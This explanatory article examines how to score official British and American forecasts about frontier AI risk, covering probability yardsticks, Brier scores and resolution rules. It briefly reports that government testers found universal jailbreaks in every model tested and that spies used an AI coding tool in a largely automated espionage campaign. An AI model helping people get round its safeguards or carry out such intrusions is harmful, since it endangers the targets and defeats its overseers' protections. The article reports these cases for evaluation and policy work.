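# How government reports on frontier AI risk compare with what later models could do

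## The reports and how they were made

Since 2023, the British and American governments and an international panel of experts have published reports on what advanced AI can do and what it might soon make possible. Most of them discuss the risks that AI could help people make biological or chemical weapons or break into computer systems, and that AI systems acting on their own could escape human control. Several reports contain predictions with dates. Some of those dates have passed, and the models that officials were trying to anticipate now exist, so the predictions can be compared with what happened.

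The main reason to check these reports is that governments rely on them when they spend money and write rules. The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the cyber defence arm of the British signals intelligence agency GCHQ, published an assessment of AI and hacking in January 2024. In the accompanying news release, *Global ransomware threat expected to rise with AI*, officials pointed to £2.6 billion of government investment in cyber security as the answer to the threat. In November 2026, Martin (2026) reported in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* that the NCSC had issued new warnings about AI alongside £70 million for a centre to find weaknesses in national infrastructure and £60 million for the first phase of a network of defensive AI agents. The government was also planning to consult on making technology companies liable for breaches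 caused by their insecure products. Officials plainly use the assessments to justify the spending, though this doesn't show that the assessments led to it.

Safeguards on the models themselves rest on the same sort of judgement. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) noted that several companies added protections to models they released in 2025 because testing could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. They say policymakers face an "evidence dilemma", because acting early may lock in measures that do not work, while waiting for firm proof may leave the public exposed. How much weight to give the next official warning depends partly on how accurate earlier ones were.

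### Frontier AI, open-weight models and uplift

The British papers of 2023 concern "frontier AI", which the UK government's *Frontier AI* defines as highly capable general-purpose models that "match or exceed the capabilities present in today's most advanced models". A general-purpose model can write code, translate, summarise documents and pass exams. The definition excludes powerful but narrow systems such as AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins. It is more useful to read "today's" as referring to each model's own day, because if it meant October 2023, a great many modest models of 2026 would count as frontier AI.

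A developer can release such a model in two ways. It can keep the model on its own computers and let customers send requests, which allows it to watch for misuse and withdraw access. Or it can publish the model's weights, the numbers set by training, so that anyone can download, run and modify the model. A model released this second way is called open-weight, though the 2023 papers mostly use the terms "open release" and "open source". The UK government pointed out that publication is permanent, that users can cheaply remove safety features, and that private use would probably go unnoticed. Anyone checking predictions may therefore need two dates for a capability, one for when a leading company's customers get it and a later one for when everyone can use it without safeguards.

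"Uplift" is how much better people do a task with an AI model than with the tools they already had, so a chatbot that repeats a textbook gives little uplift to someone who owns the textbook. The NCSC's January 2024 assessment, *The near-term impact of AI on the cyber threat*, includes a table of expected uplift for three groups of attackers across five activities. The NCSC expected novices to get "significant uplift" in phishing (tricking people into handing over passwords or opening malicious files) and none in lateral movement (spreading from one compromised machine to the rest of a network). Plain "uplift" is also a grade in the table, between "moderate uplift" and "significant uplift", and the NCSC attached no figures to any of the grades. It added "from low base" to some of the entries for novices, who could improve a great deal and still be poor hackers.

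### The British papers of October 2023

The British government published the first three reports the week before the AI Safety Summit, which it hosted at Bletchley Park at the start of November 2023. Ministers wanted the papers to inform the discussion and the attending countries to reach a shared understanding of the risks. The government's press release for the launch, *Prime Minister calls for global responsibility to take AI risks seriously*, is dated 25 October at its foot and 26 October in its text. It gives the summit's two main concerns as misuse by non-state groups, for instance in cyber attacks or the design of biological weapons, and loss of control over AI systems.

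The lead document was the discussion paper, *Frontier AI: capabilities and risks*. It covers what models could do in late 2023, how they might improve, with no fixed end date, and the harms that might follow, from labour market disruption to loss of control. Officials drew mainly on published research and received comments from eight outside reviewers, including Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning who later chaired the international report, and Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton. The paper carries disclaimers that it is not government policy and does not represent the reviewers' views. Officials said they had chosen to concentrate on evidence for risks, acknowledged that some experts thought some of those risks were overstated, and concluded that more research was necessary.

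The UK government's *Safety and security risks of generative artificial intelligence to 2025 (Annex B)* is shorter and written in the style of an intelligence service. Its unnamed analysts drew on intelligence assessments as well as research, expert opinion and open sources. They made firm judgements, using words such as "unlikely" for set ranges of probability. They left out military uses of AI. The assessment covers the period to 2025, though at one point the analysts refer to "the next 18 months", which from October 2023 would run only to about April 2025.

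The UK Government Office for Science (GO-Science), which advises ministers on scientific evidence, wrote the remaining paper, *Future risks of frontier AI (Annex A)*. Its staff reviewed the literature and consulted more than 50 experts between April and September 2023. The paper is also labelled "Not a statement of government policy", and the staff acknowledged that many of their references were preprints and invited readers to challenge the conclusions. They looked ahead to 2030 but were wary of making predictions, noting that quantitative forecasts often underestimate or overestimate technological progress. They asked experts when artificial general intelligence (roughly, AI that matches people across most mental tasks) would first arrive, and the answers ranged from 2025 to 2070 to never.

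GO-Science wrote five scenarios, each a plausible picture of the world in 2030. GO-Science's *AI 2030 Scenarios Report HTML (Annex C)*, a fuller version, explains that the scenarios differ in what the best models can do, who owns them, how safe they are, how people and businesses use them, and the state of world politics. The UK government published a revised set, *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026), on 15 June 2026, but the summit papers are the better source for what officials thought in 2023. The web versions of all three summit papers show an "updated" date of 28 April 2025, but the change log for the UK government's *Frontier AI* (2023) lists only one change on that day, the addition of Annex C.

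### The NCSC assessments

The NCSC has now published three assessments of how AI affects hacking, the most regular series of official predictions in the field. Its analysts combine classified intelligence with industry knowledge, academic work and open sources, so outsiders can read the conclusions but not all of the evidence. The assessments use the same formal language of probability as Annex B. The NCSC calls its assessment arm "the authoritative voice on the cyber threat to the UK", and the 2024 and 2025 assessments carry no disclaimer like the one on the discussion paper.

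The first report, dated 24 January 2024, covers "the next two years", although many of its judgements run only to 2025. It deals with attackers' use of AI, not attacks on AI systems. Its analysts assumed there would be "no significant breakthrough in transformative AI" in the period and said they should keep this assumption under review.

The NCSC's *Impact of AI on cyber threat from now to 2027* followed on 7 May 2025 and did not repeat it. The report says that AI is changing fast and that "Technical surprise is likely." It again covers intrusion into computer systems and excludes influence operations such as online propaganda. Pat McFadden, the minister who presented it at the NCSC's annual conference, described its release as the declassification of an intelligence assessment, according to Tech Monitor. The latest in the series, the NCSC's *Artificial intelligence and cyber intrusion*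 of November 2026, extends the forecast period to 2028. It is separate from the agency's annual report, which came out in the same month and also contains predictions about AI.

### The International AI Safety Report

The countries at Bletchley also agreed to support a continuing scientific report on advanced AI. According to the Office of the Chair of the International AI Safety Report, the British government commissioned the report and provides its secretariat through the UK AI Security Institute. Bengio chairs the report. An interim version appeared in May 2024 for the next summit, in Seoul, and the first full edition followed in January 2025.

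Bengio led 96 experts in writing that edition, *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, 2025). They included an advisory panel nominated by 30 countries, the United Nations, the European Union and the OECD. The American member came from the Department of Commerce. The experts had full discretion over the content. They reviewed existing research and made no policy recommendations. According to the disclaimer, the text does not represent the views of the governments, any individual contributor or the chair, although the chair has ultimate responsibility for it. The contributors added that they still disagreed on questions "minor and major". The experts stopped writing in early December 2024, and Bengio added a note about a strong new model that OpenAI announced afterwards.

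Two short "key updates" followed, one in October 2025 on capabilities and their implications for risk, and one on 25 November 2025 on safeguards and risk management. The November update is also available as the Australian Government's *Second key update* (2025). The second full edition came out in February 2026. More than 100 experts contributed, and the panel had members from 29 countries, but no longer from the United States. Bengio and colleagues narrowed the subject to risks that arise at the frontier of AI, dropping bias, privacy, copyright and environmental effects. They also used scenarios and forecasts from research by the OECD and the Forecasting Research Institute, and included a chapter on capabilities by 2030.

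### The American documents

The nearest American equivalent to the NCSC series is the *Annual Threat Assessment of the U.S. Intelligence Community*. Congress requires it, and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence publishes an unclassified version each year, usually in February or March. It gives the intelligence agencies' agreed view of the most serious threats to the United States, mainly over the coming year. It also covers China, Russia, terrorism and drug trafficking, so AI is only a small part of it. The agencies draw on secret sources and do not cite them, so readers see the conclusions but very little of the reasoning.

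The State Department commissioned the Gladstone action plan in 2022 from Gladstone AI, a small private company, which published it in March 2024 as *Defense in Depth*. The company's staff interviewed more than 200 people, including officials, outside experts and employees of leading AI developers. A disclaimer states that the contents do not reflect the views of the department or the government, but press coverage tended to obscure this by calling the plan a "government report". Much of the plan consists of recommendations, such as legal limits on the computing power that developers may use to train a model. The plan supports these recommendations with claims about future AI, which, unlike the recommendations themselves, can turn out to be true or false.

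### Forecasts, scenarios, syntheses and measurements

These documents contain statements of quite different types, and a fair test for one type is unfair to another.

A forecast is a claim about what will happen by a certain date, usually with some indication of probability. In Annex B, for example, the UK government judged that generative AI was "unlikely to fully automate computer hacking by 2025". Such a forecast can be checked once the date arrives, but a single result proves little, because unlikely things sometimes happen. If the things a forecaster calls unlikely never happen, the forecaster is probably giving them probabilities that are too high. Conditional forecasts are harder to check. If AI advanced more sharply after January 2024 than the NCSC had assumed, it may be unclear whether its forecasts failed or their condition did. The NCSC defined "transformative AI" as an advanced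 system "with transformative impact on society", and gave as one example artificial general intelligence, meaning autonomous systems that learn to surpass people in most intellectual tasks. An advance of that size would clearly break the assumption, but the definition does not specify how much smaller an advance could be and still count.

A scenario describes a possible future rather than a predicted one. The five GO-Science scenarios differ from one another, so at least four will not come true, which is not a fault. They are better judged by whether the set was broad enough to include what actually happened, and whether its writers identified the factors that mattered.

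Most of the *International AI Safety Report* is synthesis, which summarises what researchers know and where they disagree. For example, Bengio and colleagues judge that by 2030 progress could plausibly slow, continue at current rates or accelerate dramatically. No later event could contradict that judgement, but one can ask whether the evidence of early 2026 left all three possibilities open, and whether the writers missed or underplayed available research. A synthesis can also accurately summarise research that turns out to be wrong.

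A measurement describes what existing models can do, so it should be compared with other tests of the same models. For example, the UK government wrote in October 2023 that AI agents, models set up to carry out long series of actions by themselves, often got stuck in loops. Later agents do better, but that does not make the statement false. Further tests of the same models can still show that the original result was too low, because better prompts, tools and supporting software often get better results from a model than its first testers did. The government recognised this too.

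Most of the documents mix these types, sometimes within a paragraph, so anyone checking them has to classify each sentence separately. The table gives the most common type in each document.

| Document | Published | Horizon | Mostly |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK government, discussion paper | October 2023 | None fixed | Synthesis and measurement |
| UK government, Annex B | October 2023 | 2025 | Forecast |
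| UK government, Annex A | October 2023 | 2030 | Scenario and synthesis |
| NCSC, first assessment | January 2024 | Two years | Forecast |
| NCSC, second assessment | May 2025 | 2027 | Forecast |
| NCSC, third assessment | November 2026 | 2028 | Forecast |
| Bengio, first full edition | January 2025 | "Coming years" | Synthesis |
| Bengio and colleagues, second full edition | February 2026 | 2030 | Synthesis, with outside forecasts |
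| US annual threat assessments | Yearly | Mainly the coming year | Forecast and judgements of the present |
| Gladstone action plan | March 2024 | None fixed | Recommendations resting on forecasts |

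## Turning official wording into claims that can be checked

To score a report, a checker needs a list of separate claims, each with a date, a probability and an event that either happened or did not. Officials rarely write that way. A single sentence may contain two predictions, a description of the present and a qualification that weakens both predictions. Much of the work is therefore extracting the claims before scoring them, and two people who extract them differently can reach different verdicts on the same report.

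### From sentence to claim

The checker should first copy out every sentence about the future, including the vague ones, so that readers can later see how much of the report was too vague to test. In *Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence*, Mandel and Barnes (2014) started from 3,881 judgements in Canadian government intelligence reports. The analysts who wrote the reports had classified about 60% of these as unconditional forecasts, 15% as conditional forecasts and 25% as explanations of past or current events. Mandel and Barnes scored only the unconditional forecasts.

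When a judgement appeared both in the key judgements (the headline conclusions at the front of a report) and in the body, Mandel and Barnes counted it only once. British reports need the same treatment. In Annex B, the UK government twice judged that generative AI was more likely to amplify existing risks than to create new ones, but gave the period as "by 2025" in the summary and "over the next 18 months" further down. Under Mandel and Barnes's rule, only the summary version would count.

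The NCSC judged in January 2024 that AI would almost certainly increase the number of cyber attacks and "heighten the impact" of them within two years. This sentence contains two claims, since attacks could become more numerous without becoming more harmful. If both together are almost certain, each alone must be at least as likely, so the two can be checked separately as "almost certain" claims. The same reasoning fails for low probabilities, because someone who thinks A and B are unlikely to both happen may still think A is very likely.

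For each claim, the checker then records the subject, the threshold (how much has to happen), the date and the probability word. Here are five claims from the two British documents.

| Source | Subject | Threshold | Date | Probability word |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Annex B | Open-source models | Improve | 2025 | Almost certain |
| Annex B | Open-source models | Become more capable than the leading commercial models | 2025 | Highly unlikely |
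| Annex B | Generative AI | Fully automates computer hacking | 2025 | Unlikely |
| NCSC, January 2024 | AI | Increases the volume of cyber attacks | January 2026 | Almost certain |
| NCSC, January 2024 | AI | Heightens the impact of cyber attacks | January 2026 | Almost certain |

Even these fairly clear claims have gaps. "More capable" needs a measure. A rise in attacks would confirm the claim about volume only if AI caused some of the rise. "By 2025" is ambiguous, because strictly the period ends when 2025 begins, but an assessment of risks "to 2025" could well include that year. AI can change a lot in a year, so it seems best to record both readings and see whether the verdict changes.

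Filling such gaps by asking what the report as a whole implies lets in the checker's own opinions. Stastny and Lehner (2018), in *Comparative evaluation of the forecast accuracy of analysis reports*, extracted 99 forecasts from 41 American intelligence reports. They asked outside analysts to give their own forecasts first, then read the reports and infer a probability for each forecast. When Mandel (2019) reanalysed the data in a commentary, *Too soon to tell...*, the analysts' own forecasts and the ones they attributed to the reports correlated at 0.52. Mandel concluded that the analysts had failed to set their own views aside. Anyone checking the 2023 papers today has a worse problem, because they already know what the later models can do. The safest course is to stay close to the printed words and, ideally, to have a second person extract the claims independently.

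### What the probability words mean

In *Words of Estimative Probability* (1964), the CIA analyst Sherman Kent argued that intelligence officers should decide how likely an event is and then find language that conveys exactly that judgement. According to Dhami and Mandel's *Words or numbers?* (2021), virtually all intelligence organisations now use a fixed list of terms tied to ranges of probability, which they adopted after the intelligence failure over Iraq in 2003. Annex B and the NCSC assessments both use the British list, the probability yardstick of the Professional Head of Intelligence Assessment. The American list, in Intelligence Community Directive 203, *Analytic Standards* (Office of the Director of National Intelligence, 2015), gives two interchangeable terms for each range.

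| UK term | UK range | Nearest US terms | US range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remote chance | 0–5% | Almost no chance; remote | 1–5% |
| Highly unlikely | 10–20% | Very unlikely; highly improbable | 5–20% |
| Unlikely | 25–35% | Unlikely; improbable | 20–45% |
| Realistic possibility | 40–50% | Roughly even chance; roughly even odds | 45–55% |
| Likely or probable | 55–75% | Likely; probable | 55–80% |
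| Highly likely | 80–90% | Very likely; highly probable | 80–95% |
| Almost certain | 95–100% | Almost certain; nearly certain | 95–99% |

The British probability ranges have gaps between them, unlike the American ones. "Unlikely" covers ten percentage points on the British scale and twenty-five on the American, so anyone checking a claim has to use the scale that belongs to the document. The term most likely to mislead is "realistic possibility", which means a chance of 40% to 50%, well above "unlikely", but sounds as if it only means that something is conceivable.

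The UK government's *Explaining Uncertainty in UK Intelligence Assessment* (2025) says that a rating of high, moderate or low confidence describes how sound the basis for a judgement is, not how probable the event is. An analyst can have high confidence that an event has a 30% chance of happening. To avoid confusion between the two, American analysts are not allowed to put a confidence level and a likelihood in the same sentence. A checker therefore shouldn't convert "high confidence" into a number.

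Mandel suggests converting a range to a single number by taking its midpoint, which makes a British "unlikely" 30% and "highly likely" 85%. This is a convention, and analysts who wrote "unlikely" may have had 25% or 35% in mind. But the checker can choose the rule in advance and apply it to every claim.

Readers, however, often don't use the official ranges. Wintle, Fraser and colleagues (2019), in *Verbal probabilities*, asked 924 members of the public to read sentences from American intelligence reports and give the range of probabilities they thought the writers meant. Without guidance, the readers' ranges overlapped with the official ones by 32% on average. A link to the official table raised this only to 39%, largely because fewer than half of those given the link opened it. Printing the numbers in brackets after each term raised the overlap to 66%. Of the four terms tested, agreement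 was worst for "unlikely". Mandel and Irwin (2021), in *Facilitating sender-receiver agreement in communicated probabilities*, ran a similar experiment with 1,202 people and NATO's table, and found that numbers alone worked as well as words and numbers together. Annex B has its yardstick in a figure at the end, so many readers have probably taken its "unlikely" to mean whatever they usually mean by the word.

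One could therefore score either the probability that the analysts officially stated or the one that readers took away. The official probability is the fair test of the analysts, but the difference matters in practice. *Tracking accuracy of strategic intelligence forecasts* (Mandel and Irwin, 2021) found that Canadian forecasts were substantially less accurate when scored using readers' own interpretations of the terms instead of the official ones.

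### Sentences nobody can score

Much official writing about AI contains no probability term and most often uses "could" or "may" instead. The UK government wrote in Annex B that "By 2026 synthetic media could comprise a large proportion of online content". That sentence is correct whether or not synthetic media did, because "could" only says that the outcome was possible. Checking the claim would also require a threshold for "large proportion". *Can > Will* (Teigen and Filkuková, 2013) found that speakers tend to use "can" for the extreme end of a range. For example, they say a laptop battery "can" last three and a half hours when it usually runs out sooner. Listeners nevertheless took statements with "can" to describe probable outcomes. In an early survey of intelligence analysts, the CIA's *Def of Estimative Expressions*, respondents most often read "may" as 50%. A "could" sentence may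 therefore alarm people as much as a real forecast, even though its writer runs no risk of being wrong.

Mandel and Barnes had the same difficulty. The Canadian analysts had given no number to about 16% of their unconditional forecasts, because words such as "could" and "might" were too imprecise. Mandel and Barnes left these forecasts out of their main analysis. When they added them back at 50% as a check, the overall result worsened only slightly. Someone checking AI reports could do the same, but only as a side calculation, because treating every "could" as 50% would attribute to officials a probability they never stated.

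Reports of disagreement are no easier to test. The UK government wrote that "experts disagree on whether generative AI is a stepping stone" towards artificial general intelligence. One can check that experts did disagree in October 2023, but the officials did not predict who would turn out to be right.

A missing date matters less when the report covers a fixed period. Mandel and Barnes used the report's time frame when a sentence had none, and a checker can do the same for most of Annex B. This does not work when the writers have removed the limit. The NCSC predicted that improved tools would almost certainly reach criminals "Moving towards 2025 and beyond". Because "and beyond" sets no end date, the tools' absence in any given year would not make the prediction false. The analysts also saw a "realistic possibility that these factors may become less important over time". That sentence uses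 a yardstick term, but it adds "may" and gives no date or measure of importance.

A conditional forecast can be scored only after checking whether its condition was met. The NCSC thought AI had the potential to generate malware that evades security filters, "but only if it is trained on quality exploit data". It added that there was a realistic possibility that highly capable states held enough malware to train such a model. It therefore gave a probability for part of the condition, which outsiders can hardly verify, but none for the result. If a condition clearly failed, it is fair to leave the claim unscored. The NCSC's whole assessment could also go unscored if there was a breakthrough, because it assumed there would be none.

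The easiest sentences to misread are those saying that something has not happened yet. In Annex B, the UK government called experiments in finding software vulnerabilities "significantly less mature at this stage". This describes the state of those experiments in October 2023 and predicts nothing about later progress. But a minister deciding what to fund is likely to read it as reassurance about the next year, and a critic looking back may quote it as a failed prediction. In the next sentence, the government did make a prediction that can be checked, judging full automation of hacking unlikely by 2025.

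Some sentences are borderline. The UK government said criminals would be "less likely" to succeed in creating novel malware with AI, which compares this with other crimes and gives no number. Many other sentences say "will". In the CIA survey, both analysts and policy staff most often read "will" as 100%, but scoring it as 100% penalises a single failure very heavily, and the writer may not have intended a formal judgement. It is probably better to score these borderline sentences separately from those with a yardstick term.

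A checker should publish the whole list, including the discarded sentences and the reason for discarding each. The findings should include the share of the report that nobody can test. Otherwise a cautious writer could say only that alarming things "could" happen, score well on a few safe forecasts, and appear to have an excellent record.

### Brier scores and calibration

The Brier score is the usual way to turn such a list into a number:

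Brier score = (1/N) × Σ (fᵢ − oᵢ)²

N is the number of claims, fᵢ is the probability given to claim i, and oᵢ is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. A perfect forecaster scores 0, one who is always certain and wrong scores 1, and one who gives every claim 50% scores 0.25.

Suppose an agency makes three claims about the coming year: some AI model is highly likely (85%) to pass a certain medical exam, unlikely (30%) to find a serious flaw in a popular web browser, and highly unlikely (15%) to run a company's accounts unaided. The first two things happen and the third does not. The squared errors are 0.0225, 0.49 and 0.0225, which average about 0.18, and nearly all of the error comes from the claim about the browser.

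Now suppose the agency had also said that larger models would almost certainly appear, that more people would almost certainly use them and that companies would almost certainly spend more on chips. All three happen. At 97.5% each, these claims add almost no error, so the agency's average score falls from 0.18 to 0.09 even though it knows nothing more about AI. Annex B contains real claims like these. It judged that developers would almost certainly release larger and better language models. Its analysts also thought that unanticipated risks would almost certainly emerge, which is nearly impossible to get wrong. A report can reasonably include such statements, since readers may need them, but a score that mixes them with difficult claims is a poor measure of foresight.

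The width of the official ranges also affects the score. If an event that American analysts called "unlikely" happens, the squared error is 0.64 at the bottom of the range (20%) and about 0.30 at the top (45%). The British range for the term is narrower, so the error lies between 0.42 and 0.56. A careful checker will calculate the score at both ends of the range.

Calibration is a different property, measured by grouping claims by stated probability and counting how many in each group came true. If a forecaster is well calibrated, about three in ten of the events they call unlikely, in the British sense, should happen. Testing this takes many claims. With ten independent claims at 30% each, even a perfectly calibrated forecaster has roughly a 15% chance that at most one comes true and another 15% chance that five or more do. Claims about AI are also not independent. If models improve faster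 than expected, many of the claims will be wrong together, so twenty claims from one report may contain much less information than twenty independent ones.

A forecaster can be well calibrated and still not be much use. Someone who knows that 40% of the events on a list usually happen, and gives each one a 40% chance, is calibrated but cannot tell which ones to worry about. Mandel and Barnes therefore broke the Brier score down as the variance of the outcomes, minus discrimination (the forecasters' ability to separate events that happened from events that did not), plus calibration error. This formula also shows how easy claims can produce a good score. If 95% of the events on a list happen, the variance is 0.95 × 0.05, or about 0.05, and a forecaster who says 95% every time gets that excellent score with no discrimination.

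### How accurate intelligence forecasters have been

Most intelligence organisations do not track their accuracy, so the evidence comes from a few studies. Mandel and Barnes's study is the strongest for finished reports. They scored 1,514 forecasts that 15 analysts in the Middle East and Africa Division of Canada's Intelligence Assessment Secretariat made between March 2005 and December 2011. Internal versions of the reports had a number beside each forecast, such as 1/10 for "very unlikely", so nobody had to guess what the analysts meant. Two outside experts judged the outcomes and agreed on 90% of the 50 sampled forecasts that they both judged.

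The average Brier score was 0.074, and 94% of the forecasts were on the right side of 50%. Variance was 0.240, discrimination 0.182 and calibration error 0.016. The analysts were mainly underconfident. Events they called probable happened more often than they forecast, and events they called improbable happened less often. About a fifth of the numbered forecasts had ambiguous outcomes, and including them as partial hits and misses raised the Brier score only to 0.090.

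These are very good results, but in *Judging political judgment*, Tetlock and Mellers (2014) doubted that they showed unusual skill. The analysts scored 0 or 0.01 on over half of the forecasts, which suggests that many questions were easy. Tetlock and Mellers compared this to forecasting the weather in Phoenix, where it hardly varies, instead of St. Louis. About 96% of the forecasts were also for less than a year ahead. The experts whom Mandel and Barnes asked to rate difficulty did so afterwards, when hindsight could affect their ratings.

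In *Geopolitical Forecasting Skill in Strategic Intelligence*, Mandel and Barnes later addressed the objection that trivial forecasts had inflated the results. They collected 3,622 forecasts but could code only 2,013. They again found good calibration and underconfidence, and the key judgements were about as accurate as the rest, which is some evidence against the objection. The study doesn't show how the same analysts would have done on a new technology over two or three years.

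American findings are less favourable. *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think* (Friedman, 2025) cites an analysis of 199 judgements about nuclear proliferation from US National Intelligence Estimates, which found that the judgements were overconfident at first but improved over time. In Stastny and Lehner's study, the probabilities that readers inferred from American reports had an average Brier score of 0.252, about the same as answering 50% to every question, though given Mandel's criticism, some of the error may come from the readers.

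Friedman's own study is much larger, covering 63,130 estimates by 1,894 military and civilian officials from more than forty NATO allies and partners. When these officials gave a statement a 90% chance of being true, it was true only 57% or 58% of the time. Their average score was 0.280, worse than if they had answered 50% every time. They also tended to believe whichever proposition Friedman gave them. Some officials estimated the chance that one group had killed more civilians than another, while others estimated the reverse. Across 280 such questions, the two averages added up to 110% instead of 100%. Scores improved noticeably when officials first spent two minutes reading about earlier participants' overconfidence.

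The most likely reason that the Canadian analysts were underconfident and the NATO officials so overconfident is that the studies measured different things. The officials were answering a survey quickly, mostly about current facts, whereas the Canadians were specialists writing reports that managers would question. Official AI reports are written in a similar way to the Canadian ones, but their subject changes faster and they look further ahead, and Tetlock's earlier research found that experts did worst on longer-range forecasts. So it would be unwise to assume in advance that the AI reports were either overconfident or underconfident.

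### Preparation or prediction

Some officials would say that all this misses the point of foresight. The UK government's *AI 2030 Scenarios Report* describes scenarios as a way to find policies that hold up in a range of futures, and adds, "They are not predictions." A government that prepares for a flood that never comes has not necessarily made a mistake. A good warning may even prevent the event it describes and then look like a false alarm. Tetlock and Mellers raise a related difficulty with the Brier score. It treats predicting too much and predicting too little as equally bad, so an analyst whose only error was to miss a world war would have an excellent score.

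The objection is right about scenarios but weaker for the yardstick forecasts in Annex B and the NCSC assessments. Warnings can change how criminals use AI or how well companies defend themselves, but a British assessment is unlikely to change what an American company's next model can do. Underestimates and overestimates do unequal harm, so it makes sense to report them separately alongside the average rather than leave them uncounted.

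Readers also act on the probabilities. According to the Cabinet Office's *Risk assessment methodology*, British officials use the yardstick to calculate a likelihood score for the risk of a cyber or terrorist attack, then plot the risk on the same matrix as accidents and natural hazards. If "unlikely" should have been "likely", the risk is in the wrong place on that matrix. Changing how analysts express a probability can also change decisions. In the survey experiments in *Behavioral Consequences of Probabilistic Precision*, national security professionals who received numerical probabilities were less willing to support risky actions and more willing to gather more information.

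The US Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) requires analysts to be as clear as possible about the likelihood, timing and nature of an event, because "Clarity of meaning permits assessment for accuracy". It also tells them not to avoid difficult judgements for fear of being wrong.

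## Deciding what counts as the outcome

Two careful people can agree on what officials predicted and still disagree about whether it happened. For example, the UK government judged that generative AI was "unlikely to fully automate computer hacking by 2025". One person might say this was wrong once an AI model had broken into a test network by itself, while another might wait until criminals had used one against a real company. A checker can prevent much of this disagreement by writing a resolution rule before scoring, which states what evidence by what date would make the claim true or false.

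### Writing a resolution rule

Forecasting websites have had plenty of practice at this. In its *Question writing and submission guidelines*, Metaculus asks writers to define their terms, give exact dates, work through borderline cases in advance and name a fallback in case a source stops publishing. It also recommends a "clairvoyance test", which it credits to Tetlock. A question passes if someone who could see the future could say definitely whether the event happened. Metaculus doubts that a question about whether an AI will have a goal its creators did not supply would pass, because it is unclear how to tell one type of goal from another. The hacking judgement has the same problem, because even a clairvoyant would need a definition of "fully" to say whether it came true.

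A rule for that judgement might read:

The claim came true if, by 31 December 2025, an AI system broke into a realistic, unfamiliar network of several machines and reached a preset goal in at least five of ten attempts, with no human help after the start. Unreleased models count, and testers may switch off safeguards. The evidence must be published by 31 December 2026 and must be an evaluation by someone other than the developer or, failing that, a developer's report that describes its method.

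The words "several machines" are meant to exclude trivial cases. Without them, an AI model that ran a ready-made script against one unprotected computer could count as having automated hacking, even though nobody would be worried by it. Parallel Forecast's *Best practices for question writing* lists such "trivial pathways" among the common failures of forecasting questions.

No rule covers every case, and *Types of specification problems in forecasting* points out that ambiguity gets worse over longer periods because the world has more time to change in ways the writer did not expect. *Systematizing epistemics* describes the alternative of stating broad principles and agreeing on a procedure for settling the details later. A checker can add a sentence on the rule's purpose and name the person who will decide hard cases. Some outcomes will still be mixed. Mandel and Barnes let their coders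 record a partial occurrence, a partial nonoccurrence or an unknown. To test whether these ambiguous cases affected their results, they counted them as 0.75, 0.25 and 0.5 respectively.

### Choices that change the verdict

Almost every phrase in the rule above reflects a choice, and the choice between capability and harm matters most. The subject of the official sentence is the best guide to which one to score. The UK government's forecast that criminals would be less likely to succeed in creating novel malware was about criminals, so a laboratory demonstration wouldn't be enough to score it. Test results are enough for its forecast that open-source models would improve, because that forecast was about models. The hacking judgement could be about either. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which summarises two years of government testing, cautions that results in controlled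 tests may not carry over to real settings, where cost, delay and technical integration are obstacles. It seems fairest to score the hacking judgement once for capability and once for harm, and to print both verdicts.

A checker also has to decide whether to count models that a company has built but not released. In Annex B, the UK government judged it highly likely that governments would lack full insight into private progress. Counting unreleased models therefore penalises officials for missing something they expected not to see, although a forecaster who knows that hidden models exist can allow for them in the probability. The decision should depend on the risk, because criminals cannot ordinarily use an unreleased model, but a model could escape its developer's control before anyone outside the company had heard of it. For claims about misuse without any safeguards, the relevant date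 is later than the release of the leading closed models, because open models trailed them by four to eight months in the external data that the UK AI Security Institute used.

Safeguards raise a similar problem, because a test with them on mostly measures how well the company has protected its model rather than what the model can do. The UK AI Security Institute found "universal jailbreaks", attacks that get a model to answer many kinds of forbidden request, in every system it tested, and the answers were nearly as accurate as those of a similar model with no safeguards. But the expert time needed to find a jailbreak for biological requests rose from 10 minutes to more than seven hours between two models released six months apart. So claims about well-resourced states call for tests with safeguards off, while tests with safeguards on are more realistic for novices.

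The outcome also depends on how reliably a model must succeed. The institute usually gives a model ten attempts at each task and reports the average success rate. Researchers also measure a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled human would take to do the tasks that the model completes 50% of the time. For some attackers, that 50% threshold is far too strict. If a model has a 10% chance of success on each try and the tries are independent, it has a 65% chance of succeeding at least once in ten. A 10% success rate may be enough for a criminal sending attacks to thousands of companies, but not for someone whose first failure alerts the defenders or uses up scarce materials.

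Finally, a capability exists before anyone publishes evidence of it, so the rule above sets two dates, one for the event and a later one for the evidence. Without the second date, a checker who marks a claim false the day after its deadline may have to reverse the verdict months later. The event can also be hard to date. The UK AI Security Institute plots results by a model's first release date, but for some models released before 2025 it tested later versions. A checker reading those charts could credit a model with an ability several months too early.

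### The meaning of "by 2025"

Annex B's wording allows three deadlines for the hacking judgement: 1 January 2025 if "by 2025" is read strictly, late April 2025 if the analysts meant eighteen months from publication, and 31 December 2025 if they meant to include the whole year.

The text gives conflicting evidence about whether "by 2025" includes 2025 itself. The UK government used both "by 2025" and "over the next 18 months" for the same judgement, so its analysts apparently thought the phrases equivalent. Eighteen months from publication would end after 1 January 2025, but if they drafted the sentence in the summer of 2023, the period would end at about New Year 2025. They expected some risks to be "felt beyond 2025", which suggests that the period includes that year. But they also wrote that synthetic media could make up much of online content "By 2026". They had limited themselves to 2025,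 so they can hardly have meant the end of 2026. They probably meant its start, and by the same logic "by 2025" would mean the start of 2025.

The choice of deadline can change whether an event counts towards the outcome. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign*, published on 13 November 2025, reported that in mid-September the company had detected spies using its coding tool to attack about thirty organisations. Suppose this campaign counted as full automation, although under the rule above it would not, because people chose the targets and intervened at a few points. With a deadline of 1 January or late April 2025, the campaign came too late to count, and the outcome was the one that officials who called full automation unlikely had expected. With a deadline of 31 December, it came in time, and the squared error on a 30% forecast rises from 0.09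 to 0.49.

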